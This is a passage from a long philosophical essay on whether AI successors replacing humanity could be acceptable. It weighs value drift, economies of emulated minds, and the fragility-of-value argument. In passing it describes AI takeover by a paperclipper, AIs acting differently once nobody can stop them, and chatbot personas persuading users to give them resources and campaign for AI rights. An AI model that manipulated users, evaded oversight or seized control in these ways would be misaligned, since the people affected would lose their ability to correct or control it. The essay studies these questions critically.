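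It is less clear who would enforce the limit. Suppose each generation refuses to lose more than a fifth of its own values. After several generations the total loss could be enormous by our standards, but each generation would compare its children only with itself and find the change tolerable. The small-steps argument therefore does not show that every set of values is acceptable, but it does show how, without anyone objecting along the way, a society could reach values that its founders would have hated.

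An AI takeover would not have to happen in small steps. Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, compares two histories. In one, apes gradually evolve into humans. In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She accepts the first kind of change if each generation produces and endorses the next, but she rejects the second, however good the llamas are.

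Her reason is a preference for her own kind. She would not let anyone replace her family with smarter, kinder people, and she feels something similar about humanity. A reader replied that being hardwired does not make a preference worth following, since he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. He is right, but Panickssery says that most people share her preference and that successionists ask them to give it up, not that everyone must share it.

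She is less certain about editing herself, one gene at a time, into her distant descendant. She thinks she might agree if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. That condition doesn't limit what she could eventually become.

### What follows from accepting drift

Whether someone who accepts some drift must accept any AI successor depends on why they accept the drift. Someone who thinks the changes so far have done little harm can object to changes that would do more. Someone who accepts drift because later generations have mostly lived good lives can object to successors that live badly or feel nothing. Someone who only thinks drift is inevitable hasn't approved of any successor. Nesov made a similar point about death.

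The reductio is the biggest problem for people who think each generation has the right to choose its own values, because they have accepted a procedure without knowing what values it will produce. They can still object to an AI that seizes power to make paperclips, since it would take that choice away from everyone else. But they could not call it illegitimate if people freely adopted stranger and stranger values until their descendants cared only about paperclips.

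People who accept value drift could still call a particular AI successor bad. Someone who believes in democracy can accept that a party has the right to govern and still think its victory is a disaster. They could also limit the process of value change in advance, as constitutions limit what majorities may do. But limits on what later generations may value are themselves a small degree of lock-in, and someone would have to choose them.

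### Whether conditions bring back the alignment problem

A successionist who states a condition then needs a way to make sure the successor meets it. The table applies several conditions to a paperclipper spreading across the galaxy.

| Condition on the successor | Would the paperclipper pass? | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from humans | Yes, if people trained it on human writing | How people trained it |
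| It keeps growing and becoming more intelligent | Yes | Its size and abilities |
| People let it take over voluntarily | Only if they agreed | Whether they understood what they were agreeing to |
| It is conscious | Only if it feels something | Which machines have experiences |
| It has a much better life than ours | Probably not | What makes a life good, and whether it has one |
| It reflects well on moral questions | No | Whether its arguments are sound or merely persuasive |

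A paperclipper can meet the conditions that are easiest to check. The more demanding conditions require engineers to give an AI particular traits and confirm that it has them, which is a form of the alignment problem. Shiller's first two premises assume that we will be able to choose the traits of artificial minds. Bentham's Bulldog lists alignment as the first requirement.

An AI that lives a joyful life and leaves others in peace may be an easier target than the usual one, because it need not understand what its makers want or obey them. But if it need not obey them, nobody could safely rely on it to correct its own defects when its makers asked. Consciousness might also be harder to confirm than obedience, because people can observe whether an AI follows instructions.

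Moral reflection is also difficult to check because an AI that disagrees with us about ethics may have discovered something or may be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and then relying on the AIs to identify which values are objectively correct. But a persuasive AI could fool the philosophers. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He observes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, although few of us would want that model running the future.

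The blogger also suggests that governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, and that a legal process could let humans take back control. Agreement would offer less protection if the AIs had learned from similar data and shared the same blind spots, and the legal process would work only as long as the AIs complied with it. The blogger's proposal to test AIs on smaller decisions first is probably the most useful, though an AI might behave differently once nobody could stop it.

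A successor could also pass every test and change later. Sutton described to Patel how an AI might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorb their knowledge. He warned that this knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals that would warp or even destroy the original mind. Sutton therefore thinks AIs will have good reason to protect their minds from unwanted change. Humans who worry about their successors' values have a similar concern, and it seems unfair to call only the human concern entitlement.

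Kulveit accuses successionists of using a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim when challenged and then returning to a bolder one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bolder claim is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Shiller mostly keeps to the modest claim, since he argues only about beings whose lives we would know how to design. Jezos and bayeslord need the bolder one, because they want to go faster and rely on competition to ensure the winners are conscious.

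Anyone who holds only the modest claim has much the same reason as Yudkowsky to fear a badly designed AI. If it killed us and then spent eternity making paperclips, humanity would lose its future and Shiller's happy successors would never exist.

### Kulveit on why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks successionism appeals to people mainly because it relieves discomfort. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad that they may become obsolete, dread extinction, or want to be on the winning side. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technological progress usually improves life. If replacing humanity is a good thing, all these tensions disappear, and the people who build AI become heroes.

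Such an ideology can arise without anyone designing it. People combine and alter ideas they already have, and the combinations that make others feel better tend to spread. Kulveit lists some of these ideas, including contempt for human cruelty and stupidity, the comparison with children, claims that history has a direction, and admiration for the strong. The fight against prejudice is another. Vox reports that in 2015 Google's cofounder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. AIs may now be spreading related ideas themselves, because chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and seek protection can win users' help.

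Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development. The guest list of Faggella's symposium fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who already like the idea of artificial minds choose to work on them. Moravec was writing about mind children in the 1980s, long before most AI researchers had any reason to feel guilty.

Successionism could be true even if Kulveit is right about why it spreads. He acknowledges this, and puts his arguments against successionism in an appendix. Successionists can explain their opponents' view in a similar way. Shiller thinks our reluctance to let humanity die out comes from the kind of attachment that has also biased people in favour of their own sex or race. Since each side can explain the other's view as a comforting prejudice, these explanations do little to settle who is right.

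Kulveit's direct arguments are more useful. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making an irreversible decision about their successors. If a much wiser humanity then chose to hand over to AIs, that would be very different from losing to them in a competition. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. Vox's reporter also guesses that the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant. Faggella apparently agrees, since he told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that the symposium was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

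This is a serious problem for successionists who insist on consent. Shiller wants humanity to fade out voluntarily, which will not happen while most people want children and grandchildren. Sutton wants change to be voluntary but also says succession is inevitable, and he cannot count on both if most people refuse.

Better AIs might change some people's minds about succession. One reader of Panickssery's essay, who does not support succession, would first want to meet a proposed successor and see whether it brought the same joy as watching a child play and learn. The reader thinks we could create beings who deserve more love than humans do. Panickssery could agree that such beings were wonderful and still refuse to let them replace her family. The second reductio does not bear on that disagreement, because both of them would already have rejected the paperclipper.

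## Economies of emulated minds as a test case

AIs differ from our descendants in two ways. They get their values from training, and they exist under unusual conditions, because anyone with the hardware can copy, speed up or rewrite a program. Emulated minds (ems) let us examine the second difference separately, because they start with human values but face the same copying, editing and competition as AIs.

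This makes ems a useful test of the parity claim. Ems get their values from us, so someone who finds an em economy as alarming as a misaligned AI can't be worried mainly about where the values came from. If someone fears the AI but not the ems, they must think that something about human minds offers protection, and it is fair to ask how long that protection would last.

The test is less informative about ordinary great-grandchildren. Nobody can make a million copies of them or restore them to an earlier state, so a person could fear emulated minds without fearing great-grandchildren.

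### Values that come with the brain

Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that programmers can write a program's desires directly, whereas ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". He expects ems to have mostly the same range of desires as people, even when those desires no longer serve any purpose.

The *value-loading problem* is the problem of getting the intended values into an AI. A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* wrote that advanced AIs have this problem "and ems just don't". The commenter thought Hanson's criticism would be fair if people were demanding heavy-handed control of ems, but that it did not apply to people worried about AI.

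Not everyone agrees that ems would have the right values. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, warns that uploaded people would not be aligned with humans, or even with each other, because humans are not aligned with one another. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes nearly the opposite view. Its author imagines being emulated and notes that both copies would want to protect the same family and friends, prevent the same global disasters and find out whether P = NP. The author suggests that this may be essentially the only proof we have that alignment is possible.

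These two views are compatible because they are about alignment with different people. A perfect emulation of a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant and nobody else. Scanning a brain loads somebody's values accurately, but people still have to decide whose brain to scan. The scan also determines only the values the em starts with, not how they change later.

### Life in the age of em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tries to work out what would happen after firms learn to emulate human brains. He assumes that this happens within roughly a century, that brains remain too complicated to redesign beyond a limited set of "tweaks", and that AI is still less than halfway to human abilities when this happens. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the book is now more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

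Like Bostrom, Hanson expects cheap copying to push wages down towards the cost of hardware. He estimates that once firms have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of what it costs to run an em. The ems would be poor in that they would have to work nearly all the time to stay in existence. But they need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime, and their virtual homes could be beautiful.

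Competition also determines who gets copied. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a *clan*, and expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be as exceptional as today's Olympic champions or heads of state. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, and to get up early. He thinks that because they would be poor, their values would move back towards those of farmers, with more respect for honour, order and hierarchy and less interest in leisure and variety.

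Most of the work would be done by *spurs*, copies that an em makes at the start of the working day and that end or retire before it is over. Many would exist for about an hour. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) describes a version in which an em goes on holiday every day and makes a thousand copies of itself every morning. Each copy remembers a life of constant leisure, cheerfully works for 24 hours and then disappears, so at any moment 99.9% of the firm's ems are working.

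Most people would not agree to this, but Alexander points out that some would, and that they are the ones who would volunteer for copying. The population's values could therefore change a great deal without any em learning or reconsidering anything, which makes this an unusually pure form of value drift.

A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, and the whole era might last only a year or two by our clocks. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but those with investments could become very rich for as long as they survived.

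In *On Disowning Descendants*, written before the book came out, Hanson asks readers not to reject ems too quickly. He says parents who want to disown a son for refusing to fight in a war should first ask whether patriotism is one of their deepest values or just an opinion they adopted to serve a deeper one. He advises readers to look at the em world through its residents' eyes, see what they enjoy and are proud of, and listen to their criticisms of us. If a reader still wants to disown them after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

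The ems' contentment is weak evidence that their world is good, because firms would have chosen ems who were content. Hanson's advice is more useful for finding out what *we* value. A reader who follows it might find she minds the poverty less than she expected and minds the deletions more than she expected.

Alexander criticizes people who approve of all future values in advance, because he thinks they picture values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape was legal, and says readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. He gives Hanson credit for describing a future likely to upset such people, but isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself. Alexander admits that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, and asks whether he may defend them anyway, which Hanson's concession seems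 to allow.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Hanson's ems mostly look after themselves and their clans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already argued that competition would instead favour what he calls *superorganisms*, groups of related ems whose members are ready to give up their lives for the group's shared aims.

One advantage of such a group comes from people working much better at some times than at others. A firm could save an em at her sharpest, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks of less than an hour. But the copies have to accept deletion, and an em who cared about her own survival would try to escape.

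Training offers a bigger advantage because the gains accumulate. A superorganism could teach a million copies differently, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the brain software that imitate drugs or surgery. Most of these would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Members would then limit how often they copied themselves to avoid driving down their own wages, which ordinary ems would do only if a court could enforce the limit.

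At subsistence wages, even a modest productivity advantage can determine which ems survive. Suppose an hour of computer time costs $1.00, an ordinary em produces $1.10 of work in that hour, and a superorganism's em produces $1.50. The superorganism can afford to keep renting more computers until the price rises to $1.20, and the ordinary em then no longer earns enough to pay for the computer time it needs to exist.

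Shulman does not think volunteers would be hard to find. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Other volunteers might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if another copy could always take up her plans. Even a fairly selfish em has a reason to encourage this attitude, because if she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

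A superorganism could check its members' loyalty far more thoroughly than any army can. It could put copies of an em through exhaustive psychological tests, place them in staged situations where betrayal seemed safe, and inspect their software directly. Experience might still change an em that had passed, so each copy would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the approved version replaced it. It could staff a whole government this way, and even assign a loyal copy to watch each resident.

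Such a government would have much less value drift than any human society. The result would be very good or very bad depending on whether the approved version believed in liberal democracy, because her billion successors would never doubt her beliefs.

Shulman sees two ways superorganisms could override human values. One with bad values might take over the world. Or many might compete without restraint, each adopting any change to its minds that raised output, even if the change might alter their values. Resetting copies every few hours would not prevent this, since values could still shift from one template to the next. Earlier generations of humans and ems might consider the resulting population worthless, which is close to what Bostrom fears.

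Superorganisms could also help end the competition. Two states that distrust each other might each supply copies of their own loyal ems to a joint inspection team, allow the ems to send only short public messages, and regularly restore them to a saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Enough of these arrangements would amount to a singleton. Shulman worries that values might change too far before anyone managed this, so he suggests choosing and raising the first ems very carefully.

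In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, an Oxford seminar given in January 2010, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to intelligent programs of any kind. Ems would have a better starting point than most AIs because of their human origins, but they would still face the same evolutionary pressures.

### Hanson's case for contracts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that Shulman had underestimated how hard it is to achieve shared values. In nature and in human organisations, he argued, values are more alike within a brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. If it were easy to make everyone want the same thing, he would expect to see shared values more often on large scales.

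He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that one can copy into every part of a large mind. In real minds, values may be mixed up with everything else. As the parts of a large system adapt to different tasks, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. This objection is stronger against Shulman's general theory than against his plan for ems, because someone who copies a whole brain also copies its values, without having to know where they are.

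Hanson's better objection to the plan for ems is that if one copy becomes an excellent tax lawyer and another an excellent surgeon, there may be no way to merge them into a single template that is excellent at both. A superorganism that keeps restoring its members to one approved version therefore gives up much of what they learn. To keep that learning, it has to let them specialise and accept some drift.

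He also thinks that ems could get most of the benefits through property, contracts and trade. Before an em makes a copy, it could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Clans would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules inside a clan would take little extra effort. Accepting such a deal peacefully requires some selection, but much less than complete devotion does.

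Hanson is probably right that this makes a single worldwide hive less likely. But in his own book spurs perform most of the labor, so most of his ems also restart from a saved state before they can change much. The contract also does nothing to weaken competition, so an em could spend her afternoons writing poems only as long as she could still pay her rent.

### A head start that may not last

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, about joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulated minds a relatively known quantity because "they have our values". She then showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that sharing our values has its downsides.

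Salamon thought ems would probably improve our chances of building safe AI. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its rivals, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it develops ems that run a thousand times faster than people, they would experience those four years as four thousand years to work on safety. The country could also test its em researchers repeatedly and give them carefully limited roles.

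But she did not expect a world of ems to stay the same. Ems could design AIs faster than we can, and might replace themselves. One clan might take over. People could vary an em's brain and education and copy whatever worked, and she warned that once they start editing, brains "can become inhuman fast". She was also unsure whether to promote the technology, because the brain research it needs would speed up brain-like AI.

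About four thousand years separate us from the Chinese civilisation of 2000 BC whose values Mowshowitz said he could live with. Researchers who spent that long on their own could become just as foreign to the people who had sent them to work. Resetting them would prevent this but make them forget their discoveries. The plan therefore needs some drift to be harmless, and it relies on a human brain to keep it harmless.

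### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks the book goes wrong from the start by calling ems our descendants. He takes "descendants" to mean biological humans, and believes almost everyone else does too. He also doubts that people have changed as much as Hanson says, because Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome make perfect sense to him.

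Caplan's main criticism is that Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and other AI. Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people behave, yet he says employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, we could predict little about how ems would behave from their human origins.

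In a later post, Caplan (2016) explained why he expects most ems to be slaves in effect. Few people would regard ems as human, so they would not be legally human either. Their owners would decide which brains to copy. Owners could find out what an em was capable of by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, then threaten every other copy with pain for doing worse. They would also select ems for docility, as people have done with farm animals, which would make rebellion unlikely.

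Caplan considers this a great outcome because humans would be rich and safe, and he doesn't believe ems would be conscious. One reader asked which part of a human mind he proposed to leave out of the copy. If ems can feel, this outcome is slavery on an enormous scale.

Hanson answered some of this in *Caplan on Age of Em*. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan checked the claims on five random pages and judged 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that half the disagreements came from picturing ems as robots, and asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who fit that description.

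The speed at which ems run is a further difficulty for Caplan. Peter McCluskey pointed out in the comments that an owner who checked on a typical em once a day would see it only every three or four years of the em's life. The ems would therefore need other ems as managers, who would probably sympathise with their staff as human managers do.

The same speed is a problem for Hanson's hope that ems will leave humans alone as a kind of retired class. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If about a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance of a seizure that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or roughly 40%. This calculation treats the generations as independent, but laws that have lasted fifty generations may be more secure than new ones. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope. After they debated publicly in October, Caplan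 (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

They disagree even more about how bad that would be. At Caplan's request (Caplan 2016), Hanson rated several futures from 0 to 10. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the em era, and 4.9 to an em era in which biological humans are extinct a year later. He added that a loss of 0.1 is huge if the whole future is worth a huge amount. Caplan answered that extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that infinitely many ems would not make up for it.

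That disagreement has little to do with shared values. Caplan cares about biological people and doubts that ems feel anything, so his verdict would stay the same even if he learned that every em valued exactly what he values.

### An economy without people

Alexander thinks emulated minds could have feelings, at least at first, and worries about what employers would do to them. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a better algorithm. Banks run by software replace the shareholders, who wanted yachts. Eventually the company stops selling to parents who drive their children to football practice and supplies only the lorries that carry raw materials to other automated factories. Each change makes the company more profitable, but the result is an immense, growing economy that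 benefits nobody.

Alexander calls this an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, and he sees the age of em as a stage on the way to it. Ems at first have some leisure, then none, and then employers begin to tweak their minds. Hanson expects that many productive ems might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander adds permanent stimulants that stop a worker's mind from wandering, and a switch that gives the boss control of the worker's feelings of reward. With all of these in use, he sees "almost no interesting difference" between an em world and an economy of machines.

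In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson finds it odd to hear this from a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays. He argues that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and that Alexander is just the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy. He also thinks employers would benefit from much of what Alexander expects them to remove, since workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and friendship help people cooperate. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson complains that Caplan and Alexander share an exaggerated fear that competition will turn everyone into a docile slave.

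Hanson's reply is convincing about the first ems, since nobody would yet know how to remove friendship from a brain without damaging the rest. But he makes this claim only about the early em era. A commenter noted that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so firms would pay a great deal for research into editing ems. Firms would also learn quickly if they could experiment on a million copies.

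The rules of the economy might matter as much as the minds in it. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one participant proposed that the law treat all copies of a person as a single citizen with one vote and one basic income. Anyone who made more copies would have to divide their income among them. Another participant answered that easygoing clans would still need protection from clans that put everything into competing. Somebody would have to be strong enough to protect them. AIs could live under the same rules.

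### Where each verdict changes

The table compares what these writers think of four kinds of successor.

| Position | Human descendants | Early ems | Heavily selected ems | Designed AI | Where the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Strange but acceptable | Strange but acceptable | Probably still human enough, with no guarantees | Much like other descendants | Nowhere sharply |
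| Salamon and Shulman | Not discussed | A safer start than AI | Might lose everything we value | Very dangerous by default | Between early and heavily selected ems |
| Commenter on value loading | No special alarm | No value-loading problem | Not discussed | Has a value-loading problem | Between ems and AI |
| Caplan | The successors who count | Useful and probably not conscious | Docile, so even safer | Little different from ems | Between humans and everything else |
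| Alexander | Worrying if their values truly clash with ours | Already missing part of their humanity | Hardly different from machines | A nightmare if no people remain | Gradually, with each tweak |

Hanson included ems in the comparison to show that the argument for fearing AI proves too much. The example doesn't help him much against Shulman or Alexander, who think an em economy could well be a catastrophe and can accept that the argument applies to ems too. People feel calmer about early ems because early ems have human brains, but that reason doesn't apply to AIs.

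The parity claim becomes more plausible as competition continues. An em that has been through a thousand rounds of selection and editing may have no more in common with us than an AI that learned from our books. How soon that happens depends largely on how much of a human mind employers would find worth paying for, which Hanson and Alexander disagree about. If friendship and daydreaming make workers more productive, ems could keep them for a long time. But if someone finds an edit that removes both and cuts the computing bill by a tenth, ems who refuse it may soon be unable to afford to run.

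## Whether the fragility argument condemns other humans too

The first reductio requires descendants who are as strange as AIs but whose future is clearly not a catastrophe, and few seem to meet both conditions. Hanson would not need strange descendants to answer people who think value is fragile, because they fear even slight differences in values. No two people have exactly the same values, so the fragility argument seems to apply to everyone alive now, including the friends of those who make it.

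### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky defended the thesis in his essay "Value is Fragile", published in January 2009, a few weeks after his debate with Hanson. He claimed that the future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. But he had no problem with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share, and thought the future would look like that if things went right.

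His main reason was that human value has several parts, and losing one of them could ruin everything. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the best experience available and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel it had made a discovery or found love, but did not care whether it really had, might spend eternity in a pleasant delusion. A mind that cared about everything except subjective experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

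In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Grace's objection that the fragility argument's examples are rather special ways for values to be slightly different. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose.

Yudkowsky also wrote, more broadly, that if you began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall off rapidly. This claim counts more strongly against other humans' values, because people who all have some idea of happiness would still describe it differently.

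### How similar goals come apart

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for the broader claim is *extremal Goodhart*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure of what you want tends to stop being a good measure once someone aims at it. In the extreme version, two goals agree in ordinary cases, so people who pursue them in ordinary ways do much the same things. An agent with enormous power can search a far larger range of possibilities, most of them unlike the cases where the goals agreed. The best outcome for one goal may then be no better than a random outcome when judged by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless to almost everyone.

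Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a small example in which an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one train turn, depending on which one, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so it will choose the crash every time.

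They also prove a more general result. Suppose the world can vary continuously, and a test checks how often an AI's values differ from ours by more than some margin. However strict the test is, some set of values will pass it and still rank our worst outcome as the best. They construct such values by starting with human values and adding a very thin spike in value at the worst outcome.

The result shows that such values are possible, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show they are likely. It would be very unusual for a neighbour to agree with you about everything except one particular train crash, which he considered the best thing that could ever happen.

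Human moral theories can diverge in less contrived ways. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad under almost every moral system, because people built these systems to fit the same familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, their conclusions differ wildly. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might lead to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might lead to everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

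### Trusting nobody else

Carlsmith finds nothing in extremal Goodhart that limits it to AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons to expect an AI's values to go astray, but those also seem to apply to people. Soares expects early AI minds to be tangles of parts, with final goals that depend on how conflicts among the parts happen to resolve. Human minds are tangled too. Yudkowsky adds that a mind's false beliefs get corrected because its predictions fail, but its goals get no such correction, and the same is true of human goals.

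Some people already endorse the values that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a perfect experience repeated forever, or with bliss inside a machine that cut everyone off from reality. If they would still think so on reflection, they are in effect paperclippers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Utilitarians could also be paperclippers to one another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, get on well with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, whereas negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Shulman suggested to Carlsmith that even classical utilitarians might disagree about the exact definition of perfect pleasure.

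Someone who took this argument seriously might decide that nobody else could be trusted with the future. They could not fully trust their future selves either, since reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might alter their values a little. They would trust only their present self. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky still has some faith in other people's values.

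Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks several of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward it, but that all are open to question. He expects that a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they somehow ended up in charge. He is no fan of experience machines, but he would give up a lot to get a universe of blissful ones instead of a universe of paperclips.

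The conclusion that I alone can be trusted, and only right now, sounds absurd enough for a reductio, but part of the absurdity comes from imagining one person with the power to rearrange every galaxy. Many people would be afraid to give anyone that much power, and one reader of the essay would not trust even their present self with it. Whether fragility condemns other people depends on how bad their ideal futures would be for us.

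### Different weights and missing ingredients

Suppose Ana and Ben both value art and science, and a unit of resources can produce one unit of either. Ana gives art a weight of 0.51 and science 0.49, and Ben's weights are the reverse. Ana gains control of all the resources and spends them all on art, because she wants the highest total value by her weights.

Each unit of resources is worth 0.49 by Ben's weights and would have been worth 0.51 if he had been in charge, so he gets 0.49 / 0.51, or about 96%, of his best outcome. Ana has optimised as hard as she can for different values and has produced no science at all, but Ben has lost very little. If their weights had been two to one in opposite directions, as in an example that Cross and colleagues use, he would still have got half of his best outcome.

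Now suppose value is the *product* of the two goods, so neither is worth anything without the other. With one unit of resources, the best plan is to spend half on each, for a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An optimiser that ignores science spends everything on art and gets 1 × 0 = 0. The table compares the two ways of combining the goods.

| Art / science | Ben's share of his best outcome if the goods add up | Share of the best outcome if the goods multiply |
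|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 98% | 100% |
| 60 / 40 | 98% | 96% |
| 90 / 10 | 96% | 36% |
| 100 / 0 | 96% | 0% |

If the value of an outcome is the product of the goods in it, an outcome that lacks one of them is worthless, but a modest difference in how the goods are weighted still does little harm. A ruler who valued art and science in this way but cared somewhat more about art would split resources about 60 to 40 between them, because she would also need some science.

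Yudkowsky's three examples all fit the multiplying model, since in each one a single missing ingredient ruins the rest. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that much of what we value may work like this. A person whose only problem is severe depression may be much further from an excellent life than having a single problem suggests. So the fragility argument does condemn some living people, such as those who would happily give up contact with reality, if Yudkowsky is right that it is essential. It does not condemn everyone who ranks the same ingredients a little differently.

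Leaving out a good can also be ruinous when total value is just the sum of the goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a website whose AI should promote advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The designers tell the AI about only two of these goods. Total value rises for a while, then falls below where it started, because the AI keeps taking resources away from the goods it was not told about. If the AI eventually stops shifting resources, those goods end up at their lowest possible level, so the harm depends on how low that level is.

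Even small differences in weight can do serious harm if a good can fall below zero. Suppose the two goods are the welfare of people and the welfare of animals, with suffering counted as negative. Ana gives people's welfare a weight of 0.51 and animals' welfare 0.49, and Ben does the reverse. One possible future contains 100 units of human happiness and 100 units of animal suffering. Ana values this future at 51 − 49 = 2, so she prefers it to an empty world. Ben values it at 49 − 51 = −2, so he prefers the empty world. Cross and colleagues prove that the harm a difference in weights can do depends on which combinations of goods are possible.

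Their results are easy to misread, because by their definition a set of values is fully catastrophic if pursuing it leads to the worst outcome *available*. If the only choices in the first example were ways of dividing the resources between art and science, spending everything on art would be the worst available outcome for Ben and so would count as fully catastrophic, even though he still got 96%.

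### Agreement on reflection

Someone who thinks value is fragile could still trust other people if they expected everyone to want the same things after enough thought. Yudkowsky leans this way, and has argued that even a psychopath shares our moral framework if, once fully informed, they would take a pill that cured them. When a reader of "Value is Fragile" worried that a future built on human morality as a whole might still horrify them, someone replied that, under the hypothesis being discussed, the horror would not last long.

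Carlsmith considers this unproven. In a later essay, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that slightly different people would end up with different values on reflection. The second is that slightly different values lead to very different futures when someone optimises for them intensely. Both would have to be true for most of us to find our neighbours' ideal futures worthless. He guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values, and he would not be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose on reflection turned out to be pretty great by his own standards.

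Whether AIs would also converge depends on why people do. If people converge because their brains are alike, an AI built differently may not join them, which would give Yudkowsky the difference between humans and AIs that he needs. If people converge because reason leads any careful thinker to the same answers, AIs might converge too, and there would be less to fear from either humans or AIs.

Nobody can rely on a powerful agent to follow moral reasoning and act on it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an immortal dictator who works out what is good and does not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could also arrange never to hear them. Either could happen whether the dictator was a person or an AI.

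### Wants that level off

Most people want a comfortable home much more than they want a second million homes. If powerful people's wants level off in this way, those people might leave most of the universe for others or for moral causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's satisfaction is 100 times the square root of what they spend on themselves, plus one for every unit they give to a cause they believe in. They gain more by spending on themselves until they have spent 2,500 units that way, and then they gain more by giving to the cause. A person with 10,000 units therefore keeps a quarter of them, while a person with a billion keeps 0.00025%.

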